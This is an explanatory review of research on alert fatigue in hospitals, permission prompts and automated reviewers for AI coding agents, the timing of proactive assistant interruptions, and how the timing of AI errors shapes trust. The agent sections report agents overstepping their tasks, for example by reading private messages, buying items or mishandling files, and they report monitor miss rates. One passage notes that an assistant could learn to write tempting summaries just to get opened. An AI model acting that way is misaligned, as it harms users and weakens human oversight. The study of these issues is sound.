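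If the first figure reflects cause and effect, going from two reminders per visit to three would raise the number accepted by 5%, because the extra reminder slightly outweighs the drop in the acceptance rate. A fourth reminder would lower the number accepted by 7%. On this rough calculation, clinicians accept the most reminders when they get about three per visit, close to the study's median of 3.2. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have had patients whose needs were harder to meet. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, which doesn't fit overload.

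To test habituation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

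The two explanations also overlap for repeated alerts. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats towards overload because they rarely give clinicians new information, but people could also become habituated to them. The median share of repeats was 26% for reminders and 32% for drug warnings. After overriding an alert the first time, clinicians overrode 88% of repeats for reminders and 99.9% for drug warnings. Software that recorded the first refusal could drop most repeats with little harm, as long as it warned again when the patient's condition changed.

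Doctors often have a good reason to override a warning, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that patients are at risk. Ancker and colleagues describe a more worrying finding from a chart review, in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time.

### Removing alerts without missing the emergencies

A filter that removes false alerts will usually remove some true ones as well. Suppose the hospital adds one that removes 70 of the 98 false alerts and 2 of the 16 true ones. That leaves 42 alerts, a third of them true. If staff used to act on half of the true alerts, or 8, they now need to act on more than 8 of the remaining 14 to do better. The filter's benefit therefore depends on a change in how staff respond, which can't be measured by counting alerts.

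Acceptance rates can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Removing half of the alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists had always overridden, would have produced the same drop without anyone paying closer attention.

One common approach is to sort alerts into tiers so that only serious ones interrupt. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction warnings, but only one sorted them into tiers. Clinicians accepted 29% of the interrupting warnings at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, but the hospital with tiers didn't let them override those warnings.

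Making a warning hard to override can also cause harm. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial of a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a certain antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the second prescription after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the warnings in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed needed treatment for four patients.

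People can easily overlook an alert that doesn't interrupt them. In a randomized trial by Helen Lo and colleagues (2009), a message on the prescribing screen recommended blood tests for patients starting certain drugs. Doctors ordered the tests 41% of the time with the message and 39% without it, which was not a significant difference.

Machine learning can remove far more alerts than tiers do. Gad Segal and colleagues (2019) tested software that had learned what doctors normally prescribe and flagged only unusual orders. It flagged 0.4% of prescriptions. Reviewers judged 85% of the alerts valid, and doctors changed their orders after 43%. But we can't tell from checking the alerts how many dangerous prescriptions the software missed.

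The best evidence that fewer alerts can make patients safer comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published by Tinka Bakker and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2024. The units turned off warnings about drug combinations that experts considered low-risk in intensive care and kept warnings about high-risk ones. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. This is stronger evidence than a drop in the number of alerts overridden, which can happen just because there are fewer alerts to override.

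### Permission prompts from AI agents

Many more people now get a stream of alerts because of AI agents. An agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask for permission before an action that could do damage, and work stops until the user answers.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that when OpenAI had a second AI review requests from its coding agent, Codex, the reviewer approved about 99%. If only one prompt in a hundred should be refused,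 the prompts have a much lower positive predictive value than the hospital's alerts.

To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Human review was a weak safeguard in this study, even allowing for two limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative.

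Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since the figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who hadn't. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An agent that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could therefore be wrong, because the user may be approving out of fatigue.

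Some users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 where users had approved actions automatically and 31 where the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

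Developers have responded mainly by having agents ask for approval less often. One method is a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. OpenAI's *Auto-review* guide advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox before teaching the automated reviewer to approve more.

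The other method is to have an AI answer the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. The reviewing AI approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after 3, so the user got 3 questions instead of 720. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90% of the actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task. Anthropic introduced a similar system in March 2026 and began making it the default for most Claude Code subscribers that August. The system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with testers.

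These reviewers face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as hospital alerts do. Anthropic described an early two-stage version. Its fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the set was so small. Anthropic acknowledged that the system could be worse for someone who already reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

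Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them pay more attention to the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant to decide. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

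| | Every action | AI reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about unrequested actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The second group refused slightly less often than the first, even though a much larger share of its prompts deserved refusal. The group with rules did worst, partly because people chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Yan assigned some later participants only to that group, so the comparison is not fully random. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. The session took about 11 minutes, so people had little time to tire of the prompts. Cutting prompts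 might make more difference over a full working day.

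## When should an AI assistant interrupt someone's work?

An AI assistant should interrupt if the benefit of its help is likely to outweigh the disruption, and if waiting for a natural pause wouldn't be better. People doing desk work often reach a pause within a minute or two, so a short wait usually does little harm. Small experiments have repeatedly found that well-timed interruptions annoy people less, but there is less evidence that they improve people's work.

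A proactive assistant offers help without being asked. It can usually delay or drop a message, unlike an agent that needs permission to continue.

### Weighing the help against the interruption

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated interrupting as a bet on what the user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that scanned the email a person was reading and could open their calendar or draft an appointment. It estimated from the email's text how likely the person was to want this. In its simplest form, the rule is:

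interrupt if: P(help is wanted) × benefit of the help > cost of interrupting

Suppose a programming assistant detects a possible mistake, and pointing it out now has a 30% chance of saving the programmer 10 minutes. Interrupting now would make the programmer lose 4 minutes of concentration. Waiting until the next breakpoint, a natural pause in the task, would reduce that loss to 1 minute, but it would also reduce the benefit by a fifth because the programmer would have built more code on the mistake.

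| | Expected benefit | Cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interrupt now | 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Loses 1 minute |
| Wait for the breakpoint | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 minutes | 1 minute | Gains 1.4 minutes |

An assistant that can only speak now or never should stay silent here, and the programmer would miss useful help. An assistant that can wait should speak whenever the chance that its help is wanted is above 12.5%, compared with 40% for one that has to interrupt immediately.

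In this example, waiting would be better even if the assistant were certain that the programmer wanted its help, since waiting would gain 7 minutes and interrupting now would gain 6. Confidence that help is wanted is a reason to offer it, but interrupting to offer it immediately is justified only if waiting would lose enough of the benefit. If waiting lost half of the benefit instead of a fifth, interrupting now would be better once the probability that the programmer wanted help passed 60%.

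Horvitz's full version gives a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the software acts and whether the user wants it to. These values can change during the day, because unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating hard and a lack of help does more harm when the user is in a hurry.

He also added the option of asking the user first. Suppose opening the calendar saves 60 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 40 if they don't, while asking first saves 50 seconds or wastes 10. The software should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below about 17%, open it if the probability is above 75%, and ask if it is in between. Asking is useful over such a wide range because it wastes only 10 seconds when the user doesn't want the calendar.

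The hard part is finding the numbers. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or just set the probability at which it would ask and the probability at which it would act. Its timing was based on observations that people spent longer on long emails before turning to their calendars, so it waited longer to offer help when an email was long. If nobody answered its question, it apologized and disappeared.

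### How long should it wait?

Waiting for a pause is risky because one may never come. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, describe a policy in which the software holds a message until the person is free or a time limit runs out.

Computers recorded when 113 Microsoft employees were busy. Each employee had defined "busy" for themselves, based on which program they were using and whether someone was talking in the office. Over three working days, there were 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds. Most ended within one or two minutes.

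The average delay for a message would be a little longer than that, because more messages arrive during long busy spells than short ones. A message arriving at a random moment in a busy spell would wait about 53 seconds, based on the average and spread of the spells' lengths.

If busy spells are equally likely to end at any moment, the rule for waiting is simple:

keep waiting while: value lost per minute of delay < rate at which busy spells end × cost of interrupting

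Busy spells last 43 seconds on average, so they end at a rate of about 1.4 per minute. In the programming example, waiting for a breakpoint saves 3 minutes of lost concentration. Continuing to wait is therefore worthwhile unless each extra minute of delay loses more than about 4 minutes of value (1.4 × 3), and few messages are that urgent.

Some messages keep their value for a while and then lose it suddenly. A reminder about a meeting that starts in ten minutes can wait a few minutes, but it is useless after the meeting. The software may do best to hold such a message until the person is free or until shortly before its value drops, whichever comes first. If a message's value never falls quickly, the software should wait until the person is free, however long that takes.

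### Early experiments with breakpoints

Psychologists have found that people who watch someone wash dishes or make a bed largely agree on where one part of the activity ends and the next begins. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, describe three sizes of these boundaries, or breakpoints, in computer work. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint could be switching from editing code to testing it, a medium one switching to another file in the same project, and a coarse one leaving the project to use a media player.

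Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether breakpoints in a task are better moments for interruptions. They had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark the breakpoints. Sixteen people then did similar tasks, such as correcting a document, while a full-screen window periodically appeared with a news story and a question about it. The researchers predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be just after a correction and the worst would be during one.

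People reported 56% less annoyance when interrupted at the predicted best moments than at the worst, and 43% less than at random moments. They also felt less frustrated and less rushed. But the timing did not significantly affect how well they thought they had done the task.

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, chose when to interrupt people using earlier measurements of pupil size, which increases with mental effort. Twelve people took an average of 2.1 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the best moments, 6.7 seconds at the worst and 5.7 seconds at random ones. The best and worst moments were only a few seconds apart, so even a short delay could help. People also reported less annoyance at the best moments, but these differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

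In both experiments, people had to respond immediately, and a researcher watched their screens and triggered each interruption by hand. Bailey (2007) reported that software could time interruptions automatically. It detected breakpoints reasonably well in new tasks, but was worse than expected at distinguishing their sizes. Holding notifications until a breakpoint made people less frustrated and quicker to react than delivering them immediately.

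Interruptions delayed people by seconds in these experiments, while the programming example assumed minutes. If the programmer would lose 7 seconds now or 2 seconds at a breakpoint, the assistant in the example should interrupt immediately, for an average gain of 173 seconds compared with 142 for waiting. The real delay is probably longer than 7 seconds, because a person who has moved the mouse again may still be trying to remember what they were doing. The best policy depends heavily on the time lost to an interruption, which designers rarely know.

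### Programming assistants that speak first

Most of the recent experiments are with programmers, whose editing software can record much of what they do. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions in a chat window beside the code. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could expand, so an unwanted one took little time to dismiss. In a randomized experiment, people completed 12% to 18% more tasks with this proactive assistant than with one that only answered questions.

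When the proactive assistant made suggestions more often, the share of people who preferred it fell by half, even though people still got more done with it than with the ordinary assistant. A company that judged an assistant only by output could therefore choose a schedule that its staff dislike, and they might eventually turn the assistant off.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers tried three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second offered help and edited code without being asked, when the researchers expected a pause in the work. The third did the same and also showed a cursor where the AI was working and let people hold a conversation beside a particular piece of code.

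People took less time to understand the AI's responses when it offered help unprompted than when they had to ask. But the unprompted help also disrupted their work, and they often couldn't tell what the AI was doing. The visible cursor and local conversations reduced both problems. People may tolerate an interruption better if they can see it coming, even if its timing doesn't change. Some participants also felt they understood their own code less well, which wouldn't show up in a count of finished tasks.

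### Five days of real programming

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied professional developers doing their normal work. JetBrains, which makes programming software, added a proactive assistant to one of its editors. Fifteen developers used it for at least five days and completed the final survey. The assistant offered suggestions for improving code on 229 occasions, at three stages of the work:

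| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened by the developer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished set of changes) | 155 | 52% | 44% to 60% |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 30% to 62% |
| After the developer had rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 19% to 46% |

A suggestion counted as "opened" if the developer chose to look at it, whether or not they used it. Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one developer compared these offers to advertising. The rates stayed fairly steady over the five days, so novelty probably doesn't explain the interest in reviews after a commit.

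The confidence intervals are rough calculations from the counts and treat every offer as independent. On that basis, the gap between commits and rejected edits is unlikely to be chance, while the gap between commits and unclear requests easily could be. But the offers came from only 18 computers, and just 8 were still active on the fifth day. A few enthusiastic developers who made many commits could have raised the figure for commits considerably. A sample this small can reveal a large difference worth testing again, but not a reliable rate for developers in general.

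The offers also differed in content as well as timing, which a larger sample would not fix. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a rejected edit it offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. Developers may have been refusing the AI's ideas rather than objecting to the timing. A better test would randomly vary whether the same offer of a review came after a commit or in the middle of the work.

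Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to code in conversations that the assistant started, compared with 101.4 seconds in conversations they started themselves. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to good timing. But they compared offered help with requested help, rather than well-timed help with badly timed help.

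The gap likely has other causes too. Of the 50 requested answers, 42% were example snippets that developers had to adapt, compared with 15% of the 33 unrequested ones. Most of the other answers were patches that the software could apply directly. Developers may also have asked about harder problems. The statistical test was designed for matched pairs, but the researchers made the groups equal in size by randomly picking 33 of the 50 requested answers, so the p-value of 0.0016 deserves some caution.

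In the survey, about two-thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated the suggestions as reliable. Good timing can get people to look at a suggestion, but they still have to check whether it's right.

### The same help at better and worse moments

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing timing on its own. Thirty-two people answered general knowledge questions while sensors measured small changes in sweating and software tracked their mouse movements. The system used these signals to predict when someone was struggling and offered an explanation written by a language model.

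Every participant tried three versions of the assistant. One adjusted its timing towards the moments when that person seemed to need help, one adjusted it in the wrong direction, and one adjusted it at random. Accuracy rose from 41% to 62% with the first version. The share of moments when people needed help but didn't get it fell from 51% to 23%.

That is better evidence than a count of opened suggestions because it measures whether people answered correctly. But a system that misses fewer struggling people also gives more help where it matters, so some of the improvement may come from helping with the right questions rather than at the right moment within a question.

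### Predicting when a programmer will say yes

An assistant can also avoid interruptions by predicting which suggestions people will reject. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that makes this prediction from signs such as typing speed, pauses, how often the programmer undoes a change, and how many suggestions they have accepted so far. It doesn't use the code or the suggestion itself. If acceptance seems very unlikely, the language model doesn't run at all.

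The filter was trained on 2,318 suggestions, of which programmers had accepted 426 (18.4%). Once switched on, it blocked about 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose to 34.2%.

Removing bad suggestions can't explain all of that increase. Out of 100 suggestions, programmers originally accepted about 18. If the filter had blocked 35 suggestions, all of which they would have rejected, they would have accepted 18 of the remaining 65, or 28%. They actually accepted 34.2%, or about 22 out of 65, so they were accepting suggestions that they would previously have rejected. They may have taken suggestions more seriously once there were fewer, as people did with rare advice in Noti and Chen's experiment. They may also have become used to the tool or moved on to easier work. The study can't separate these explanations because it only compared the periods before and after the change, with just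 nine regular users.

Acceptance is also an incomplete measure of value. The expected-value rule multiplies the chance that help is wanted by its benefit, but the filter estimates only something like that chance. A warning about a security hole might have a 5% chance of acceptance and still be worth more than ten routine line completions.

### Letting writers set the triggers

Writers pause both when they are thinking and when they are stuck, and software can't distinguish the two. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked users to help solve this problem. Sixteen employees of a large software company used an experimental writing assistant for a week. Each could create several AI "partners", such as one that finds evidence or one that argues the other side.

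The writer chose which events could trigger each partner: a pause of about five seconds, the end of a sentence, or selecting some text. The writer also described in plain language when the partner's help would be useful, such as when a claim lacked evidence. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared in the margin and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag revealed the suggestion, usually phrased as a question.

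| Event | Offers | Ignored | Writer opened the suggestion | Writer also asked the AI to write or revise text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 36% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting text | 145 | 35% | 65% | 54% |

Selecting text was the best sign that a writer wanted help, perhaps because it is already close to asking for it. Pauses were the worst sign, although they are the standard example of a good time to interrupt. Writers judged the timing mainly by whether a suggestion fitted what they were trying to do, and less by what had triggered it. One writer complained that a partner didn't appear when it should have.

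Writers ignored 58% of the offers overall, but still gave the timing an average of 7.9 out of 10. Ignoring a tag took almost no effort, since they could keep typing. If an unwanted tag wastes two seconds, it is worth showing for a 10% chance of saving half a minute. A designer who can't predict the right moment can therefore make badly timed offers less disruptive.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the timing rules improved anyone's writing. The writers may also have been more forgiving because they had designed their own partners.

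### How does a language model decide to speak?

A language model produces output only when software runs it, and in a proactive assistant this usually starts with an event trigger, a simple rule such as "five seconds without typing". Triggers are predictable and take little compute, but this one would fire whether the writer was stuck or just thinking. The assistant therefore also needs a gate, a separate step that determines whether it says anything.

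In Zhang and colleagues' assistant, the gate is a small, fast language model. After each event, it receives the writer's goal, the current text, the last 15 seconds of keystrokes and the conditions the writer has set. It then picks up to two partners, or none, in less than a second. A different model takes about eight seconds to write the suggestion, so the tag appears before the text.

Systems also differ in whether they decide to interrupt before or after generating a message. Al Awad and colleagues' filter runs before the language model, which saves computing power. The assistant in Chen and colleagues' experiment writes its suggestions first and then decides whether it is a good time to show them. This uses more computing power but lets the assistant consider each suggestion's content, which matters if one fixes a serious bug and another renames a variable.

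Developers can also train a model on people's preferences about when it should speak. Real examples are scarce, because few people will put up with a badly timed assistant for long enough to teach it. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used simulated people instead:

1. A language model planned a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented people, whose backgrounds roughly matched those of US adults.
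2. At various points in the week, an assistant proposed some help, and the simulated person reacted to its timing, tone and level of independence.
3. The researchers used about 100,000 of these reactions to train a small model that can run on a phone.
4. As a real person uses the assistant, their feedback adjusts the model's internal activity without retraining it.

In a test, 34 real people more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses, and they reported more trust and satisfaction as it adapted. The simulated preferences may still be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Human raters judged 67% of a sample usable for training, 25% borderline and 8% unusable. Work also made up 24% of the simulated people's scheduled activities, compared with 6.5% in a matched survey of real Americans, so the model may have learned more about working hours than about time at home.

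None of these gates fully applies the expected-value rule, because they mostly estimate whether a message is relevant or welcome and leave out how much it would help and how much value would be lost by delaying it. Relevance alone isn't enough, since models in the group-chat tests posted relevant messages too soon. Kuo and colleagues suggest that future assistants could learn from which offers developers open and dismiss. That would provide plenty of data, but an assistant trained only to get its messages opened might learn to write tempting summaries instead of choosing better moments.

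### Asking, warning or carrying on

An AI agent that works on its own for an hour faces a similar choice whenever it is unsure what the user wants. It can stop and ask, or guess and carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidelines for how their models should behave in such cases.

OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, from 2024, told models to ask a question when a request was notably unclear and a person was there to answer. It told them to answer without asking if the output was going straight into another program. Later versions also tell models to state their assumptions, which lets a user correct a wrong guess without answering a question first.

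Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It tells Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But it also says that a pause is usually most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

The expected-value rule supports this distinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has misunderstood a request, and asking would take 2 minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes, carrying on would waste an average of 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the user could undo the wrong choice in 5 minutes, carrying on would waste an average of only 1 minute, so the agent should continue and tell the user what it assumed.

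The guidelines also cover unrequested warnings. Anthropic wants Claude to share relevant information by default. If Claude finds a second bug while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point out the second but doesn't have to fix it. OpenAI asks its models to mention briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, and then to respect the user's decision.

The example of the second bug leaves open when Claude should mention it. If the two bugs are unrelated, the end of the task is a natural breakpoint and the delay does almost no harm. If the second bug means that the first fix won't work, Claude should tell the user before spending an hour on it.

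## Does it matter when the AI makes its mistakes?

Early mistakes seem to reduce people's use of an AI more than late ones do, but late mistakes can lower their final rating of it more. Psychologists call the extra influence of first experiences primacy and that of the latest experiences recency. The evidence for each comes largely from experiments that measured different things at different times, which may explain much of the apparent conflict.

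### Early errors and reliance

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which an algorithm made a substantial error, either when people had just started using it or after extended use. The early error caused a substantial, lasting drop in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one.

The timing of the AI's errors stopped making a significant difference when people had more control over how they used its predictions. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which despite its title summarizes research on the timing of AI errors, describes this control as the ability to adjust how much they rely on the AI. After early errors, people may give up on an algorithm if they can only accept or reject its answers, but may keep using it if they can give those answers a little less weight.

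*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) measured both trust and reliance. Its 208 participants judged 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly whether the error came early or late, and soon recovered in both groups. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it recovered too. In both papers, early errors changed people's behavior more than late ones did, but the papers differ on whether the change lasts.

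Kahr and colleagues also concluded that late errors reduced trust less than early ones, perhaps because people had already seen the system perform well. Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, draws on this experiment and several others, including one with four sessions over two weeks. Kahr found that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it, and cautions that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

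### Late errors and final ratings

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* that trust was lowest when the AI made a severe error at the end. They asked 364 people online to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting teenagers from harmful content. For each of 14 images, participants saw an AI's label, said whether they agreed with it, and then saw the right answer.

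Some groups saw no errors. The others saw exactly one, always a false alarm about something harmless, which came first, last or at a random point. It was either severe or minor, according to ratings the researchers had collected from other people. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
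|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor-error groups | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A severe error lowered trust wherever it came, most of all at the end, while a minor one made almost no difference in any position. The participants in the last column saw no errors, and their two averages still differ by 0.14, which gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance.

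The figure of 2.72 overstates the evidence that a severe error is worse at the end than at the start. The two groups differ by 0.26 points. If each had about 45 people, the margin of error is about 0.27 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Freel and colleagues don't list it as significant.

They also argue that late, severe errors are especially harmful in military settings. Compared with no error, such an error lowered trust significantly among the military operators (by 0.85 points) but not among the moderators (by 0.55). But when tested directly, the effect of timing and severity did not differ significantly between the settings (p = 0.58).

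An experiment with a robot gives clearer evidence of a recency effect. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, in one of three orders. They rated the robot's competence after each video, played a short memory game, then rated the robot as a whole. The analysis covered 53 people.

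On a seven-point scale, final trust averaged 2.59 when the failures came last, 3.68 when they came first and 3.65 when they came in the middle. The ratings people gave between videos averaged about the same in all three groups. The order therefore changed people's overall impression of the robot but had little effect on how they judged its performances along the way. Failures at the start lowered final trust no more than failures in the middle, so there was no sign of a primacy effect.

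Final ratings and behavior can also diverge within one experiment. In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters had people estimate the percentage of orange pixels in an image, see an AI's estimate and then revise their own. The AI was wrong in 10% of trials. Among the 197 people analyzed, trust was significantly higher when the errors came early than when they came late, but the weight people gave the AI's advice did not differ significantly. Mesters suggests that most participants may not have noticed the errors, though enough must have noticed for the trust ratings to differ.

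The apparent effect of a mistake can depend on how researchers measure people's impressions. *Judging Robot Ability* describes six studies in which 2,660 people played a competitive game with a robot. Odd behavior affected what people said about the robot's competence even when it was rare, but it affected indirect measures of their impressions only when it was fairly common. A single mistake may therefore affect people's ratings without affecting indirect measures.

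### A simple rule for trust

Imagine that trust runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. After each case, it moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if the AI was right, or a fifth of the way towards 0 if it was wrong:

new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for an error. Real people don't all start at 0.5, and *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* found that trust depended on what people expected of the AI. But the rule is enough to show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives the results for ten cases with at most one error.

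| | Trust after the tenth case | Average trust over the ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Error first | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Error fifth | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Error last | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The same reactions to AI errors can look like recency or primacy, depending on how researchers measure trust. An error at the end of a session lowers final trust the most, so a researcher who asked for one rating at the end would report recency. A researcher who averaged ratings from the whole session would report primacy, because an error at the start lowers average trust the most.

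This happens because an error at any point leaves trust 0.2 lower than a success would have, and the gap shrinks by a fifth with each later case. The final rating therefore includes the full effect of a late error but only part of the effect of an early one. An early error lowers the average more because it affects all ten ratings, while a late error affects only one. A fairer comparison would measure trust the same number of cases after each error. Three cases later, for example, the gap would be 0.10 for both.

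The difference between measures may also explain some of the disagreement among older robot studies. Desai and colleagues proposed measuring trust by the area under its curve over a whole session, which is much like averaging it. According to a later paper on trust in robots, they found that early failures led to much lower trust than late ones. Luebbers and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which people were slightly more likely to take control of a robot when its reliability dropped in the middle or late in a run, but that result was inconclusive. Measurement can't explain every disagreement, though. Freel and colleagues cite two studies that both measured people's trust in robots, and one found that failures at the end did more harm while the other found that severe errors at the start did.

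### What the rule can't explain

Under this rule, no error has a lasting effect. If the AI makes an error first and then succeeds nine times, trust ends only 0.03 lower than it would have been without the error. The rule also predicts that trust will fall by 0.10 if the error comes first and by 0.19 if it comes last, because trust has further to fall once it has built up. *When Algorithms Err* found the opposite for people's reliance, where the loss was larger and lasted longer after the early error.

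The rule doesn't fully fit Freel and colleagues' results either. A severe error on the first image still lowered trust by 0.42 points after 13 correct answers, compared with 0.68 points for a severe error on the last image. The early error had about 60% of the effect of the late one, rather than the roughly 5% expected under the rule. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that an early error can have a lasting effect on trust even in the experiment best known here for recency.

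One possible explanation is that people learn less from each case as they gain experience. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and moves towards 1 after a success and towards 0 after an error. It moves a third of the way after the first case, a quarter after the second, and so on, down to a twelfth after the tenth. A single error in the ten cases lowers trust by 0.17 if it comes first and by 0.08 if it comes last. After an error in the first case and five successes, trust is still 0.13 lower than it would have been without the error.

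With this slower updating, both orders end with trust at 0.83, because every case has the same weight. Equal weighting is sensible if the AI's accuracy never changes, because the order of its successes and failures is then irrelevant to how good it is. If the developer keeps updating the AI, recent cases are better evidence and people should give them more weight. An early error would leave final trust lower than a late one only if people's updating slowed down even faster than in this example.

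Another possibility is that people who lose trust in the AI stop checking whether it is right. Suppose someone ignores the AI whenever their trust is below 0.45, and learns nothing from the cases where they ignore it. Under the original rule, an error on the first case lowers their trust to 0.4, where it stays however well the AI performs. An error on the last case leaves their trust at 0.75, so they keep using the AI and soon regain trust in it. The loss of trust would therefore be lasting after an early error and brief after a late one, as in *When Algorithms Err*.

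It could also explain why timing didn't matter when people had more control. A person who gives the AI less weight but keeps using it will still see when it is right. Participants in Kahr and colleagues' experiment received advice on every case, which may be why their reliance recovered even after an early error.

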